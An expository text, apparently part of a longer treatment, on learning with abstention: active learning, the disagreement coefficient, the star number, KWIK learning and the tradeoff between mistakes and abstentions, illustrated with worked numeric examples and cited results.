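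The learner needs few labels when the hypotheses are thresholds. The t-th question to arrive is in dispute only if no earlier question lies between it and the true cut, so it must be the closest of the first t questions to the cut on one side or the other. At most two of the t questions can be closest in this sense, and the questions arrive in random order, so the t-th is one of them with probability at most 2/t. Adding up these probabilities gives fewer than 28 requests, on average, for the first million questions. In the earlier interval example, by contrast, the algorithm requests every label if the true interval is empty.

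The algorithm requests a label for the next question with probability equal to the unanimity rule's abstention rate. If that rate falls like c/t after t questions, for some constant c, the algorithm requests about c·ln m labels over m questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, used this connection to turn results about error-free abstention into results about active learning. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), the algorithm achieves exponential savings in labels if and only if the unanimity rule's coverage rises at a fast rate. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) studies the same connection without assuming that any hypothesis is correct.

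Wiener and colleagues trace both effects to one quantity, the size of the smallest part of the sample that gives the same version space as the whole sample. Call it n̂. For thresholds it is at most two, because the highest example labelled no and the lowest labelled yes imply all the other labels. The labels that the algorithm requests determine the version space by themselves, so it must request at least n̂ of them. Wiener and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, it requests no more than the largest value that n̂ takes along the way. They also prove that after m labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

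P(DIS(V)) ≤ (10·n̂·ln(e·m/n̂) + 4·ln(2/δ)) / m

A small n̂ means both few requests and few abstentions. The theorem is looser than the direct argument for thresholds. With n̂ = 2, a thousand examples and a 1% risk, it allows abstention on 16.5% of questions. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, removed the logarithm that multiplies n̂. The new bound uses the largest value of n̂ up to that point and a different constant.

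The disagreement coefficient θ also helps explain why label requests can grow so slowly. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz analyse a version of the algorithm that collects disputed questions in batches. Let Δ be the current probability of the disagreement region. Every surviving hypothesis agrees with h\* outside the region, so it makes all its errors inside. A survivor with error above Δ/(2θ) is therefore wrong on more than a fraction 1/(2θ) of the disputed questions, and it survives k random labels from the region with probability at most e^(−k/(2θ)). A large enough batch removes all such hypotheses with high probability. The rest have error at most Δ/(2θ), so the new region has probability at most θ·Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

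So each batch halves the abstention rate. For a thousand thresholds, ten batches of 56 labels bring it below 0.1% with a 1% risk of failure. A learner that labels every question it receives needs 23,026 labels to get the same guarantee from the bound θ·ln(N/δ)/m. The active learner still has to look at many questions to find disputed ones as they become rare, but it labels only those.

Other strategies can learn with fewer labels. The algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner requests a label for every disputed question it encounters, even when the answer will probably rule out very few hypotheses. If the learner could choose its questions freely, it could use binary search to find the right one of a thousand cuts with ten labels. Hanneke's survey covers several methods that sometimes need fewer labels, but they are more complicated and less well understood.

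### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on the distribution of questions and on which hypothesis is correct, but the star number s from the previous section depends on neither. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) call the set of questions that s measures a star set, and they call the hypothesis whose answers can change one at a time the centre of that set.

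Suppose the ring from the previous section is in one of four drawers, and each hypothesis places it in a different one. Take "the ring is in drawer 4" as the centre:

| Hypothesis | Ring in drawer 1? | Ring in drawer 2? | Ring in drawer 3? | Ring in drawer 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in drawer 4 (centre) | no | no | no | yes |
| It is in drawer 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| It is in drawer 2 | no | yes | no | no |
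| It is in drawer 3 | no | no | yes | no |

The centre answers no to the first three questions, and each of the other hypotheses differs from it on exactly one of them, so these questions form a star set of size three. Adding the question about drawer 4 would break the star set, because every other hypothesis also differs from the centre on that question. If the centre is correct and only the first three questions ever come up, the learner has to open all three drawers to be certain of the answers.

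*Localization of VC Classes* (2016) also describes the star number using a graph. For a given set of questions, the graph has a dot for each pattern of answers that the class allows, and a line joins two dots if their patterns differ in exactly one answer. The star number is the largest number of lines that can meet at one dot, over all choices of questions.

A class of K hypotheses has a star number of at most K − 1, because each question in a star set needs its own hypothesis, other than the centre, that disagrees with the centre on that question and no other in the set. The drawers reach this limit, but many classes stay below it. The four hypotheses in the earlier table have a star number of 2. With h2 as the centre, Q2 and Q3 form a star set, since h4 disagrees with h2 only on Q2 and h1 disagrees only on Q3. No set of three questions is a star set.

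A thousand thresholds also have a star number of only 2. One question on each side of the cut forms a star set, because the cut can move past either one without passing the other. Three questions cannot form a star set, because at least two lie on the same side, and the cut cannot move past the farther one without also passing the nearer one.

The star number is infinite for intervals because, starting from an interval that contains none of the chosen points, switching to a single-point interval can change the label of any one of them without changing the others. It is also infinite for rectangles and for linear separators in two or more dimensions. Hanneke and Yang show that a minimum width makes it finite for intervals. If questions lie between 0 and 1 and every interval has width at least w, the star number is between 2/w, rounded down, and that number plus 2. For example, a minimum width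 of 0.1 gives a star number between 20 and 22. The VC dimension is never larger than the star number but can be far smaller. For intervals it is 2.

### The rate for learners that never err

In full, Jiang's result on error-free learning is that the best learner's average abstention rate after n random labelled examples lies, for the worst distribution and correct hypothesis, between

min(s, n + 1) / (2e(n + 1)) and min(s, n + 1) / (n + 1)

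for every class in which some two hypotheses agree on one question and differ on another. Here e is about 2.718.

The proof of the upper limit generalises the argument about thresholds. Suppose we draw n + 1 questions, set one aside at random and label the others. The unanimity rule abstains on the question set aside only if some hypothesis agrees with h\* on all the labelled questions but differs from it on this one. We mark every question on which the rule would abstain if that question were the one set aside. For each marked question, some hypothesis differs from h\* on that question and on none of the other n. The marked questions therefore form a star set centred at h\*, so there are at most s of them, and the probability that the question set aside is marked is at most s/(n + 1).

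The lower limit comes from a star set of size s, where s is between 2 and n + 1 and the centre is the correct hypothesis. In this example, s − 1 of the questions have probability 1/(n + 1) each, and the last question has the remaining probability. Each of these s − 1 questions is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is at least 1/e. When a question is missing, the learner has to abstain on it, because the hypothesis that differs from the centre only on that question also fits the sample. The average abstention rate is therefore at least (s − 1)/(e(n + 1)), which is at least s/(2e(n + 1)) because s is at least 2.

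For the four drawers and a hundred examples, the limits are about 0.5% and 3%. The advantage over the finite-class bound appears when the list is long but its star number is small. With a thousand thresholds and a thousand examples, the average abstention rate is at most 0.2%. The finite-class bound, with a 1% risk, guarantees only that the rate is at most about 70%.

Those limits concern the average over samples, and a particular sample can be unlucky. Hanneke showed that with probability at least 1 − δ the unanimity rule's abstention rate is at most of order (s + ln(1/δ))/n for any distribution, and Jiang improved the constants to

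(6.33 / n) · (min(s, n) + ln(2/δ))

With a 1% risk, this bound gives 4.6% for the thousand thresholds. For the four drawers and a thousand examples, it gives 5.3%, while the older bound for finite classes gives 0.7%. When there are only a few hypotheses, a high-probability guarantee is therefore tighter if it uses the number of hypotheses.

The star number also limits what active learning can achieve. Hanneke and Yang prove that if the star number is finite, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whatever the distribution. If it is infinite, then for some distributions every strategy for choosing which examples to label needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, so active learning has essentially no advantage over labelling random examples.

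### When each number is informative

Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest value of θ, over all distributions and all choices of the correct hypothesis, equals the star number s. The largest value of n̂ over all samples also equals s. A researcher who knows nothing about the distribution therefore loses nothing by using s, which depends only on the hypotheses. But when s is infinite, as it is for linear probes with adjustable weights, it shows only that some distributions give large values of θ. To learn whether the distribution at hand is one of them, the researcher has to bound θ for that distribution.

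For decision trees, which classify by testing one feature at a time, θ can depend strongly on how the data are arranged. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) considers trees that test at most d features, each only once, on the way to an answer. If n data points fill a regular grid, θ grows no faster than (ln n)^d. If the n points instead lie along a diagonal, so that all the features of a point have the same value, θ is at least n. This is because a tree can use one feature to cut off everything below a chosen point and another to cut off everything above it, which lets it change the answer for that point alone.

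θ depends on a correct hypothesis that the learner doesn't know and on a distribution that the learner may know only from samples. According to course notes from the University of Washington, θ is often impossible to calculate outside very regular situations, such as uniform distributions with symmetric geometry, and authors often show only that it is finite.

A short list of fixed hypotheses avoids most of this difficulty. Anyone with enough unlabelled questions can run all the hypotheses on them, estimate the distances between hypotheses, and calculate θ treating each hypothesis in turn as the correct one. For the four hypotheses in the table this gives 2, 4/3, 3/2 and 4/3, so θ is at most 2 whichever is correct. The current abstention rate is even easier to estimate, as the share of unlabelled questions on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. For such a list, θ and s are useful mainly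 for predicting how many labels are needed to lower that rate.

All these predictions assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Even if the region has a probability of only 0.1%, someone who picks the questions by hand can take them all from inside it. The unanimity rule still makes no errors then, but θ and s no longer limit how often it abstains.

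## Knows-what-it-knows learning

For some hypothesis classes, the number of abstentions is limited however the questions are chosen. Each time the learner abstains and then sees the correct answer, it can rule out some hypotheses, and after a known number of abstentions it may have none left to rule out. Li, Littman and Walsh built a model of learning around this count in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) and called it KWIK.

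### The protocol

KWIK learning is a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and an allowed failure probability δ. Answers can be numbers or yes/no.

1. The adversary picks a correct hypothesis h\* from the class and keeps it secret.
2. The adversary picks a question x and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner either predicts the answer or abstains, ⊥.
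4. If it predicts, the prediction must lie within ε of h\*(x). A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure.
5. If it abstains, it observes the correct answer, either exactly or with random noise.
6. The game returns to step 2 and may go on for ever.

A KWIK learner must keep the probability of a failed run to at most δ. It must also keep its number of abstentions below a fixed number B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound, however long the run lasts and whatever questions the adversary picks. Ideally, B grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the quantities that describe the class, such as the number of variables. For yes/no answers, "within ε" means correct.

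The learner gets no feedback when it predicts, so it can't find out during the game that a prediction was wrong. The KWIK bound limits how many times the learner abstains, but not when. A learner with a bound of 999 may abstain on all of the first 999 questions, but over a million questions it answers at least 99.9%.

### Learning the cheapest path

Li and colleagues designed the model for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent's choices determine what data it sees, so the data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. For example, an agent that never takes a certain road collects no data about it. Several efficient methods address this by tracking which parts of the environment the agent has learned accurately and encouraging it to explore the rest. Li and colleagues wanted to state what a learner must guarantee for such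 a method to work.

Their introductory example is a small map with three paths from a start to a goal. Each stretch of road has a known list of three numbers. Its cost is the dot product of that list with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent doesn't know. A stretch with the list [1, 1, 1] therefore costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Every path contains four such stretches, and the paths differ in the rest:

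| Path | Other stretches | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper first gives 15 for the bottom path, but its later calculation gives 14, which is right.)

The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest stretches, and observes costs of 3 for [1, 1, 1] and 1 for [1, 0, 0]. An ordinary regression method might fit these costs with the weights [1, 1, 1]. The middle path then looks cheapest, so the agent takes it again, sees nothing new, and never finds the top path.

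A KWIK learner considers every weight vector that fits the costs it has observed. The two observed costs require the first weight to be 1 and the other two to add up to 2, which leaves the vectors [1, 2 − c, c] for any number c. All of them give a cost of 2 for [0, 1, 1], so the agent knows that the bottom path costs 14 without having tried it. They give different costs for [0, 0, 1], because its cost is c. The agent provisionally treats this stretch as having a cost of 0, which makes the top path look cheapest, and takes that path on its second trip. It observes a cost of 0 for the stretch, so the last weight must be 0.

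This is the unanimity rule applied to an infinite class with numerical answers. A learner can work out the cost of any list that is a linear combination of lists it has already seen. With d weights, at most d lists can be independent of all the earlier ones, so the learner abstains at most d times and the agent takes at most d trips along a path that isn't the cheapest.

### Memorisation and enumeration

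If there are finitely many questions and no noise, the learner can memorise the answers. It abstains the first time each question comes up, records the answer and repeats it afterwards. This works for any hypothesis class, and the KWIK bound is the number of possible questions.

For a finite class of hypotheses, Li and colleagues give what they call the enumeration algorithm. The learner follows the unanimity rule and, whenever it abstains, removes the hypotheses that the observed answer contradicts. Its KWIK bound is |H| − 1, for the following reason:

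- The learner abstains only if at least two surviving hypotheses give different answers.
- At most one of those answers is correct, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis.
- The correct hypothesis always survives. After |H| − 1 abstentions it must be the only one left, and the learner never abstains again.

The enumeration algorithm follows the same procedure as the active-learning algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which requests a label only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, but the two differ in who picks the questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use a version of KWIK in which the learner sees the correct answer after every question, including those it has answered. The extra answers remove no hypotheses for the enumeration algorithm, as in active learning.

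The four hypotheses in the earlier table have a KWIK bound of three. If h3 is correct, an adversary can force all three abstentions by asking Q4, Q2 and Q3 in that order. The answers remove one hypothesis each, first h2, then h1, then h4. If Q2 had come first, its answer would have removed both h1 and h2, and the learner would have abstained only twice.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a small hypothesis class with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who is in the bar and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take 2ⁿ abstentions, which is over a million for 20 patrons. But there are only n(n − 1) ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most n(n − 1)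 − 1 abstentions, which is 379 for 20 patrons.

With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Carl, there are six possible combinations of instigator and peacemaker. If a fight breaks out when only Ann and Bob are there, one of them is the instigator and Carl is the peacemaker. The owner still can't predict whether there will be a fight when Ann comes alone, but she can predict a quiet evening when Ann comes with Carl, because there would be no fight whether the instigator is Ann or Bob.

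A finite class always has a finite KWIK bound, but the bound can be far worse than the results for random questions. Take 1,000 thresholds with cuts at the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and suppose the true cut is at 1,000. The adversary first asks about 1. Only the hypothesis with its cut at 1 gives yes, so the learner abstains, observes no and removes that one hypothesis. The adversary then asks about 2, and so on up to 999, and the learner abstains all 999 times. By contrast, the active learner of the last section requested fewer than 28 labels, on average, for a million random questions. Thresholds have a star number of 2, so the star number doesn't limit the KWIK bound.

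Sayedi and colleagues show that |H| − 1 is the best possible bound for yes/no answers if every group of two or more hypotheses has a question on which exactly one member differs from the rest. The adversary keeps asking such questions and each time makes the majority's answer correct, so the learner can remove only one hypothesis at a time. Thresholds and the ring in the drawers both meet this condition.

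### Infinite classes and combined learners

Some infinite classes also have small KWIK bounds. Suppose the answer to each question x, a point in the plane, is its distance from an unknown point c. After the first abstention, the learner knows that c lies on a circle around the first question. After the second, it knows that c is one of the at most two points where two circles meet. If two points remain, it can still answer any question on the line through the first two questions, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. It abstains a third time on the first question off that line, and the answer determines c. Li and colleagues prove a bound of d + 1 for the same problem in d dimensions.

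They also show how to combine learners. Suppose that a researcher has k hypothesis classes, each with its own KWIK learner, and knows only that the correct hypothesis is in one of them. The combined learner puts every question to all k learners. It answers if they all predict the same thing. Otherwise it abstains, passes the correct answer to the learners that abstained, and discards any learner whose prediction was wrong. If the individual KWIK bounds are B₁ to Bₖ, the combined bound is

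(k − 1) + B₁ + … + Bₖ

At most B₁ + … + Bₖ of the abstentions happen because one of the k learners abstained. The rest happen because learners disagreed. Each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, and the learner for the right class is never eliminated, so there are at most k − 1 disagreements. The total is therefore at most B₁ + … + Bₖ + k − 1. The paper prints 1 − k in place of k − 1, but its proof gives k − 1. If each class contains a single hypothesis, its learner never needs to abstain, so the total is at most k − 1, which is the enumeration bound.

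In the paper's example, one class contains distances from an unknown point on a line, |x − c|, and the other contains straight-line functions, mx + b. The combined learner abstains on x = 2 and observes 2, then abstains on x = 8 and observes 4. Only c = 4 fits these answers in the first class, and only m = 1/3 and b = 4/3 fit in the second. For x = 1 the first learner predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3, so the combined learner abstains again, observes 3, and discards the straight lines. It has abstained three times, fewer than the bound of five, because both learners needed the same first two answers.

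All but one of the learners in such a combination may use a class that doesn't contain the correct hypothesis. If one of them could abstain forever, so could the combined learner. The definition of KWIK rules this out by requiring the bound on abstentions to hold even when the correct hypothesis is outside the class. It drops only the accuracy requirement in that case.

### Noisy observations

With noise, one observation no longer settles an answer. The simplest case is a coin that comes up heads with unknown probability p. There is only one question, "what is p?", and each abstention lets the learner see one toss. If it could observe p directly, it would abstain once. With tosses, it has to abstain until the share of heads is close enough to p. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that

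(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

tosses are enough to bring the estimate within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185 abstentions. For ε = 0.01 it comes to 18,445, because each tenfold gain in accuracy costs a hundred times as many tosses.

In reinforcement learning, each transition probability can be treated as the bias of a separate coin. An environment with ten states and four actions has 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 transition probabilities, one for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. Li and colleagues run a coin learner for each and divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among them, so that the chance of any failure stays below δ. At the same ε and δ as before, each learner needs 485 observations, compared with 185 for a single coin, so the KWIK bound for the whole environment is 400 × 485 = 194,000.

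Noise also makes it harder to choose between hypotheses. Suppose that two fixed hypotheses each predict the probability of heads for a range of different coins, and one of them is right. If the learner could observe the probabilities themselves, a single disagreement would expose the wrong hypothesis. When it sees only heads or tails, Li and colleagues have it proceed as follows:

1. If the two predictions are within ε of each other, it answers with their average.
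2. Otherwise it abstains, observes the toss, and adds to each hypothesis's score the squared difference between its prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.
3. After (8/ε²)·ln(3/δ) such disagreements, it discards the hypothesis with the higher score.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the third step comes after 3,276 disagreements. For k classes, each with its own learner, the disagreements add a term of order (k/ε²)·ln(k/δ) to the bound, on top of the individual learners' abstentions.

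Noise also makes linear regression, the problem in the path example, much harder. Without noise, the KWIK bound is d, the number of weights. For the noisy case, Li and colleagues cite a method from Strehl and Littman's *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a bound of order d³/ε⁴. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, reduced this to order d/ε⁴ for a fixed limit on the size of the weights. Both noisy bounds leave out logarithms. In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.1, d/ε⁴ is still about 41 million, before any constant or logarithm.

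Their method measures how well earlier observations cover a new question. It keeps a square matrix Q, which starts as the identity matrix, and assumes that every question is a vector x of length at most 1. If the vector Qx is shorter than a threshold α, the learner answers with a least-squares estimate. Otherwise it abstains, observes a noisy answer, and updates the estimate and Q:

Q ← Q − (Qx)(Qx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀQx)

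Suppose α = 0.1 and the adversary keeps asking about the same x of length 1. The length of Qx is 1 at first, then 1/2, then 1/3. After ten abstentions it is 1/11, which is below α, so the learner starts answering. If the adversary then switches to a direction at right angles to x, Q has not changed in that direction, and the learner abstains ten more times.

Walsh and colleagues bound the number of abstentions using the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d and always stays positive. Each update lowers it by at least half the squared length of Qx, which is at least α²/2 when the learner abstains. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 2d/α² times, whatever the adversary asks. The bound depends on ε and δ because α must be small enough that a short Qx guarantees an accurate answer despite the noise.

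Walsh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stock-trading task, with 20 runs of 250 steps for each kind of agent. The agents that used it to direct their exploration learned faster than both an agent that used Strehl and Littman's method and one that used ordinary linear regression with no deliberate exploration. An agent that explored at random a tenth of the time failed to find the correct model.

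### Two older models of learning

KWIK combines features of two older models, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning and mistake-bound learning. Valiant introduced PAC learning, which the papaya example illustrated, in 1984. Littlestone introduced mistake-bound learning in 1987. In that model, the learner has to answer every question as it arrives and is judged by how many errors it makes over an unlimited sequence.

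| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Chance, from a fixed distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When correct answers arrive | With the initial sample | After each mistake | After each abstention |
| May the learner abstain? | No | No | Yes |
| What the theory counts | Examples needed to make the error rate low | Mistakes | Abstentions |

KWIK learning is more demanding than mistake-bound or PAC learning. For yes/no questions without noise, a KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. Any mistake-bound learner can also be converted into a PAC learner. Li and colleagues note that reversing either conversion can greatly reduce efficiency.

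Rivest and Sloan's reliable learners also had to avoid errors, but they faced random questions, and the theory limited the share on which they abstained. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which an error carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, if the learner saw the correct answer in every round. A KWIK learner will therefore abstain any number of times to avoid one error, so the total penalty for its abstentions can be very large.

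### Conjunctions

Li and colleagues use conjunctions to show how demanding knows-what-it-knows learning can be. A conjunction is a rule that outputs yes exactly when every condition on some list holds. Here, each condition requires one of n true-or-false variables to have a particular value. A mistake-bound learner can learn any such rule with at most n + 1 mistakes.

The learner starts with all 2n conditions on its list. No question can meet them all, so the learner answers no. Whenever that answer is wrong, it crosses off every condition the question failed to meet. Suppose there are three variables and the correct rule is "the first is true and the third is false". The learner answers no to the question (true, true, false), which is a mistake. It crosses off three conditions and keeps "first true", "second true" and "third false". It then answers no to (true, false, false), which is another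 mistake, and crosses off "second true". The list now matches the correct rule.

The first mistake removes exactly n conditions, one for each variable, and every later mistake removes at least one of the n that remain, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. It never wrongly answers yes, because its list always includes every condition in the correct rule.

A KWIK learner can't rely on answering no. For each of the 2ⁿ possible questions, some conjunction gives yes only to that question. Suppose the adversary asks each question once and the correct answer is no to all but the last. Before the last question, there is always one conjunction consistent with the earlier answers that gives yes to the current question and another that gives no, so the learner has to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. With 20 variables, this is 1,048,575 abstentions, while the mistake-bound learner makes at most 21 mistakes.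 Memorising every answer would take at most 2ⁿ abstentions, so knowing that the rule is a conjunction saves the KWIK learner at most one abstention in the worst case.

Li and colleagues give a weaker figure, of order 2^(n/2), which for 20 variables is about a thousand. Even that grows exponentially.

On the long run of questions whose answer is no, the mistake-bound learner answers no each time and makes no mistakes, although it has no proof that its answers are correct. The KWIK learner must abstain whenever it lacks that proof, and each abstention counts against it. Sayedi and colleagues give an example equivalent to finding a ring in one of 2ⁿ drawers, in which a mistake-bound learner makes at most one mistake but a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. They conclude that very few problems can be solved effectively under KWIK's rules, and they study learners that may make a few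 mistakes.

### Open problems from 2008

Li and colleagues knew of no single number that does for KWIK what the VC dimension does for PAC learning. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) supplied one for yes/no answers without noise, which also covers learners allowed a fixed number of mistakes. When no mistakes are allowed, this dimension is the length of the longest sequence of questions and answers in which the hypotheses that fit the earlier answers still disagree on each new question. An adversary can present that sequence, and a learner that must never err has to abstain on every question in it. The dimension is 3 for the four hypotheses in the table and 999 for the thousand thresholds. It is infinite for thresholds with a cut anywhere on a line, because the adversary never runs out of disputed questions.

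Li and colleagues also asked whether there is a general way to turn a KWIK learner for exact answers into one that tolerates noise. Walsh and colleagues' regression method greatly improved the bound for one important class, but its argument depends on the hypotheses being linear, so it doesn't give a general method. Li and colleagues asked whether selective sampling methods, which request labels at random with a changing probability, could be adapted for KWIK learning. These methods limit the expected number of mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner must, with high probability, make none.

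The last of their four open problems was what to do when the correct answers come from outside the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extended the definition to cover this case in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. They proved that an efficient learner under the new definition still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

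## Accepting some errors to answer more often

A learner that always answers can learn a finite class with very few mistakes. Course notes from UBC describe the halving algorithm, which gives the majority answer of the remaining hypotheses and then sees the correct answer. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. With 1,024 hypotheses, it makes at most ten mistakes and never abstains. The enumeration algorithm from KWIK learning makes no mistakes on the same class but may abstain 1,023 times.

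The gap is this wide because the learner can learn more from a mistake than from an abstention. When it answers with the majority and is wrong, it rules out every hypothesis in the majority, whereas after an abstention the majority may prove correct, and the learner then rules out only the minority. In the earlier table, the majority is wrong about Q4, which leaves h2 as the only remaining hypothesis.

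### A fixed number of mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues use this difference to design a learner that may make up to k mistakes and abstains as little as possible. It sees the correct answer after every question, so it knows when it has made a mistake. With 1,024 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, it counts the surviving hypotheses on each side of a question and compares the smaller side with √1,024 = 32:

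- If the minority has fewer than 32 members, the learner gives the majority's answer.
- If the minority has 32 or more, the learner abstains.

Each abstention removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there are at most 32 abstentions before the mistake. If a majority answer is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses survive. The learner then switches to the unanimity rule and abstains at most 30 more times. The general bound for one mistake is 2√|H| abstentions, or 64 here. Adjusting the cut-off as the version space shrinks lowers the bound to about √(2|H|), or 45.

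For k mistakes the bound is

(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1))

With k = 2, this gives about 30 abstentions for 1,024 hypotheses, roughly ten before the first mistake, ten between the two mistakes and ten after the second. With k = 0, it gives 1,024 abstentions, one more than the enumeration bound.

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a well-known puzzle in which someone wants to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, she has to try every floor from the bottom up. With two, she can drop the first from widely spaced floors until it breaks, then use the second to check the floors in between. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg, and a learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs.

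Counting hypotheses takes too long when the class is very large, so Sayedi and colleagues also give faster methods for particular classes. One is for monotone disjunctions, rules that answer yes when at least one variable on some list is true. The learner tracks which variables are on the list, which are off it and which are undecided. When the variables it has already placed don't settle the answer, it abstains if exactly one undecided variable is true, and the correct answer then shows where that variable belongs. If two or more are true, it answers yes, and if that is wrong, none of them is on the list. Each abstention therefore settles at least one variable and each mistake at least two. With 20 variables and M mistakes, the learner abstains at most 20 − 2M times. It makes at most ten mistakes, compared with 20 for a standard learner that always answers.

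Their method for linear classifiers uses random sampling to estimate the share of the version space that supports each answer to a question. If every example has length 1 and lies at least γ from a correct boundary through the origin, the number of abstentions is at most on the order of R^(1/k)·ln R, where k is the number of permitted mistakes and R = (1 + √d/γ)^d in d dimensions. This bound is of little use for the activations of a language model. In 4,096 dimensions with γ = 0.1, it is on the order of 17 million abstentions even if 4,096 mistakes are permitted.

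### The extended Littlestone dimension

Bounds based on |H| don't apply to infinite classes. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) found the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee when it always answers, now called the Littlestone dimension. Zhang and Chaudhuri's *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* defines the extended dimension as the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on a learner allowed k mistakes.

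The adversary's plan can be represented as a tree of questions. If the learner answers a question, the adversary makes that answer wrong. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the answer specified in the plan. Either way, the plan moves to another question. Some hypothesis in the class must fit all the answers along each path. At each disputed question, the best learner works out the largest total the adversary could still force after each of a wrong yes, a wrong no and an abstention, and picks the option with the smallest total.

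For a finite class, the dimension is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. For thresholds it equals this t. With 1,024 thresholds, the results are:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions: bound from Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and abstentions together: exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
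| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from permitting the first mistake or two. With five permitted mistakes the total is ten, the same as for halving, so a learner can turn half of halving's ten possible mistakes into abstentions without raising the total. Permitting more than five doesn't lower it further.

For thresholds with a cut anywhere on a line, the dimension is infinite for any fixed number of mistakes. For some other infinite classes, allowing one more mistake can make it finite. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and the correct answer is yes to all but at most three of them. A learner that may make three mistakes never needs to abstain, because it can answer yes to every new question. If it may make only two, the adversary can force any number of abstentions.

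Zhang and Chaudhuri find a similar cut-off when the class doesn't contain the correct rule. They assume that some hypothesis in the class is wrong on at most l questions. If the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, the adversary can force unlimited abstentions even when the class contains a single hypothesis. Once the learner has made all its permitted mistakes, any new question may be another exception, so it has to abstain on all of them. If the number of permitted mistakes, k, is at least l, the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most e·(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)). For 1,024 hypotheses and one exception, this bound is 5,567 with one permitted mistake and 261 with two.

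### When labels come only after abstentions

These learners see the correct answer even after they predict, whereas KWIK learners see it only when they abstain. KWIK's rule does no harm to KWIK learners because they abstain whenever their hypotheses disagree. But a learner that sometimes answers despite disagreement could, under the same rule, follow a wrong hypothesis forever without finding out.

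*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using the example of devices such as smart speakers, which can classify a request themselves or send it to a more accurate model in the cloud. The classifiers in the class may also abstain on some inputs. The benchmark is the classifier that abstains least among those that never err. The learner tries to make few mistakes while abstaining not much more often than the benchmark.

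The learner discards every classifier it sees make an error. If the survivors all give the same output, the learner gives that output too, which is safe because the benchmark always survives. Otherwise it abstains with a small probability p and gives an answer from one of the survivors the rest of the time.

The random abstentions work as spot checks. Whenever a surviving classifier errs, the learner has a probability p of abstaining, seeing the correct answer and discarding that classifier. An adversary can't avoid the checks, because it must choose the question and answer before the learner randomly decides whether to abstain. A classifier therefore survives w errors with probability at most (1 − p)^w ≤ e^(−pw). With N classifiers, the chance that any of them survives ln(N/δ)/p errors is at most about δ. Every mistake the learner makes is also an error by a surviving classifier, so with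 high probability it makes at most about N·ln(N/δ)/p mistakes. Over T questions, the checks add at most about pT abstentions.

For four classifiers, a million questions, p = 0.002 and a 1% risk, this comes to about 12,000 mistakes and 2,000 excess abstentions. The bound that Gangrade and colleagues state has a larger constant and allows about 120,000 mistakes.

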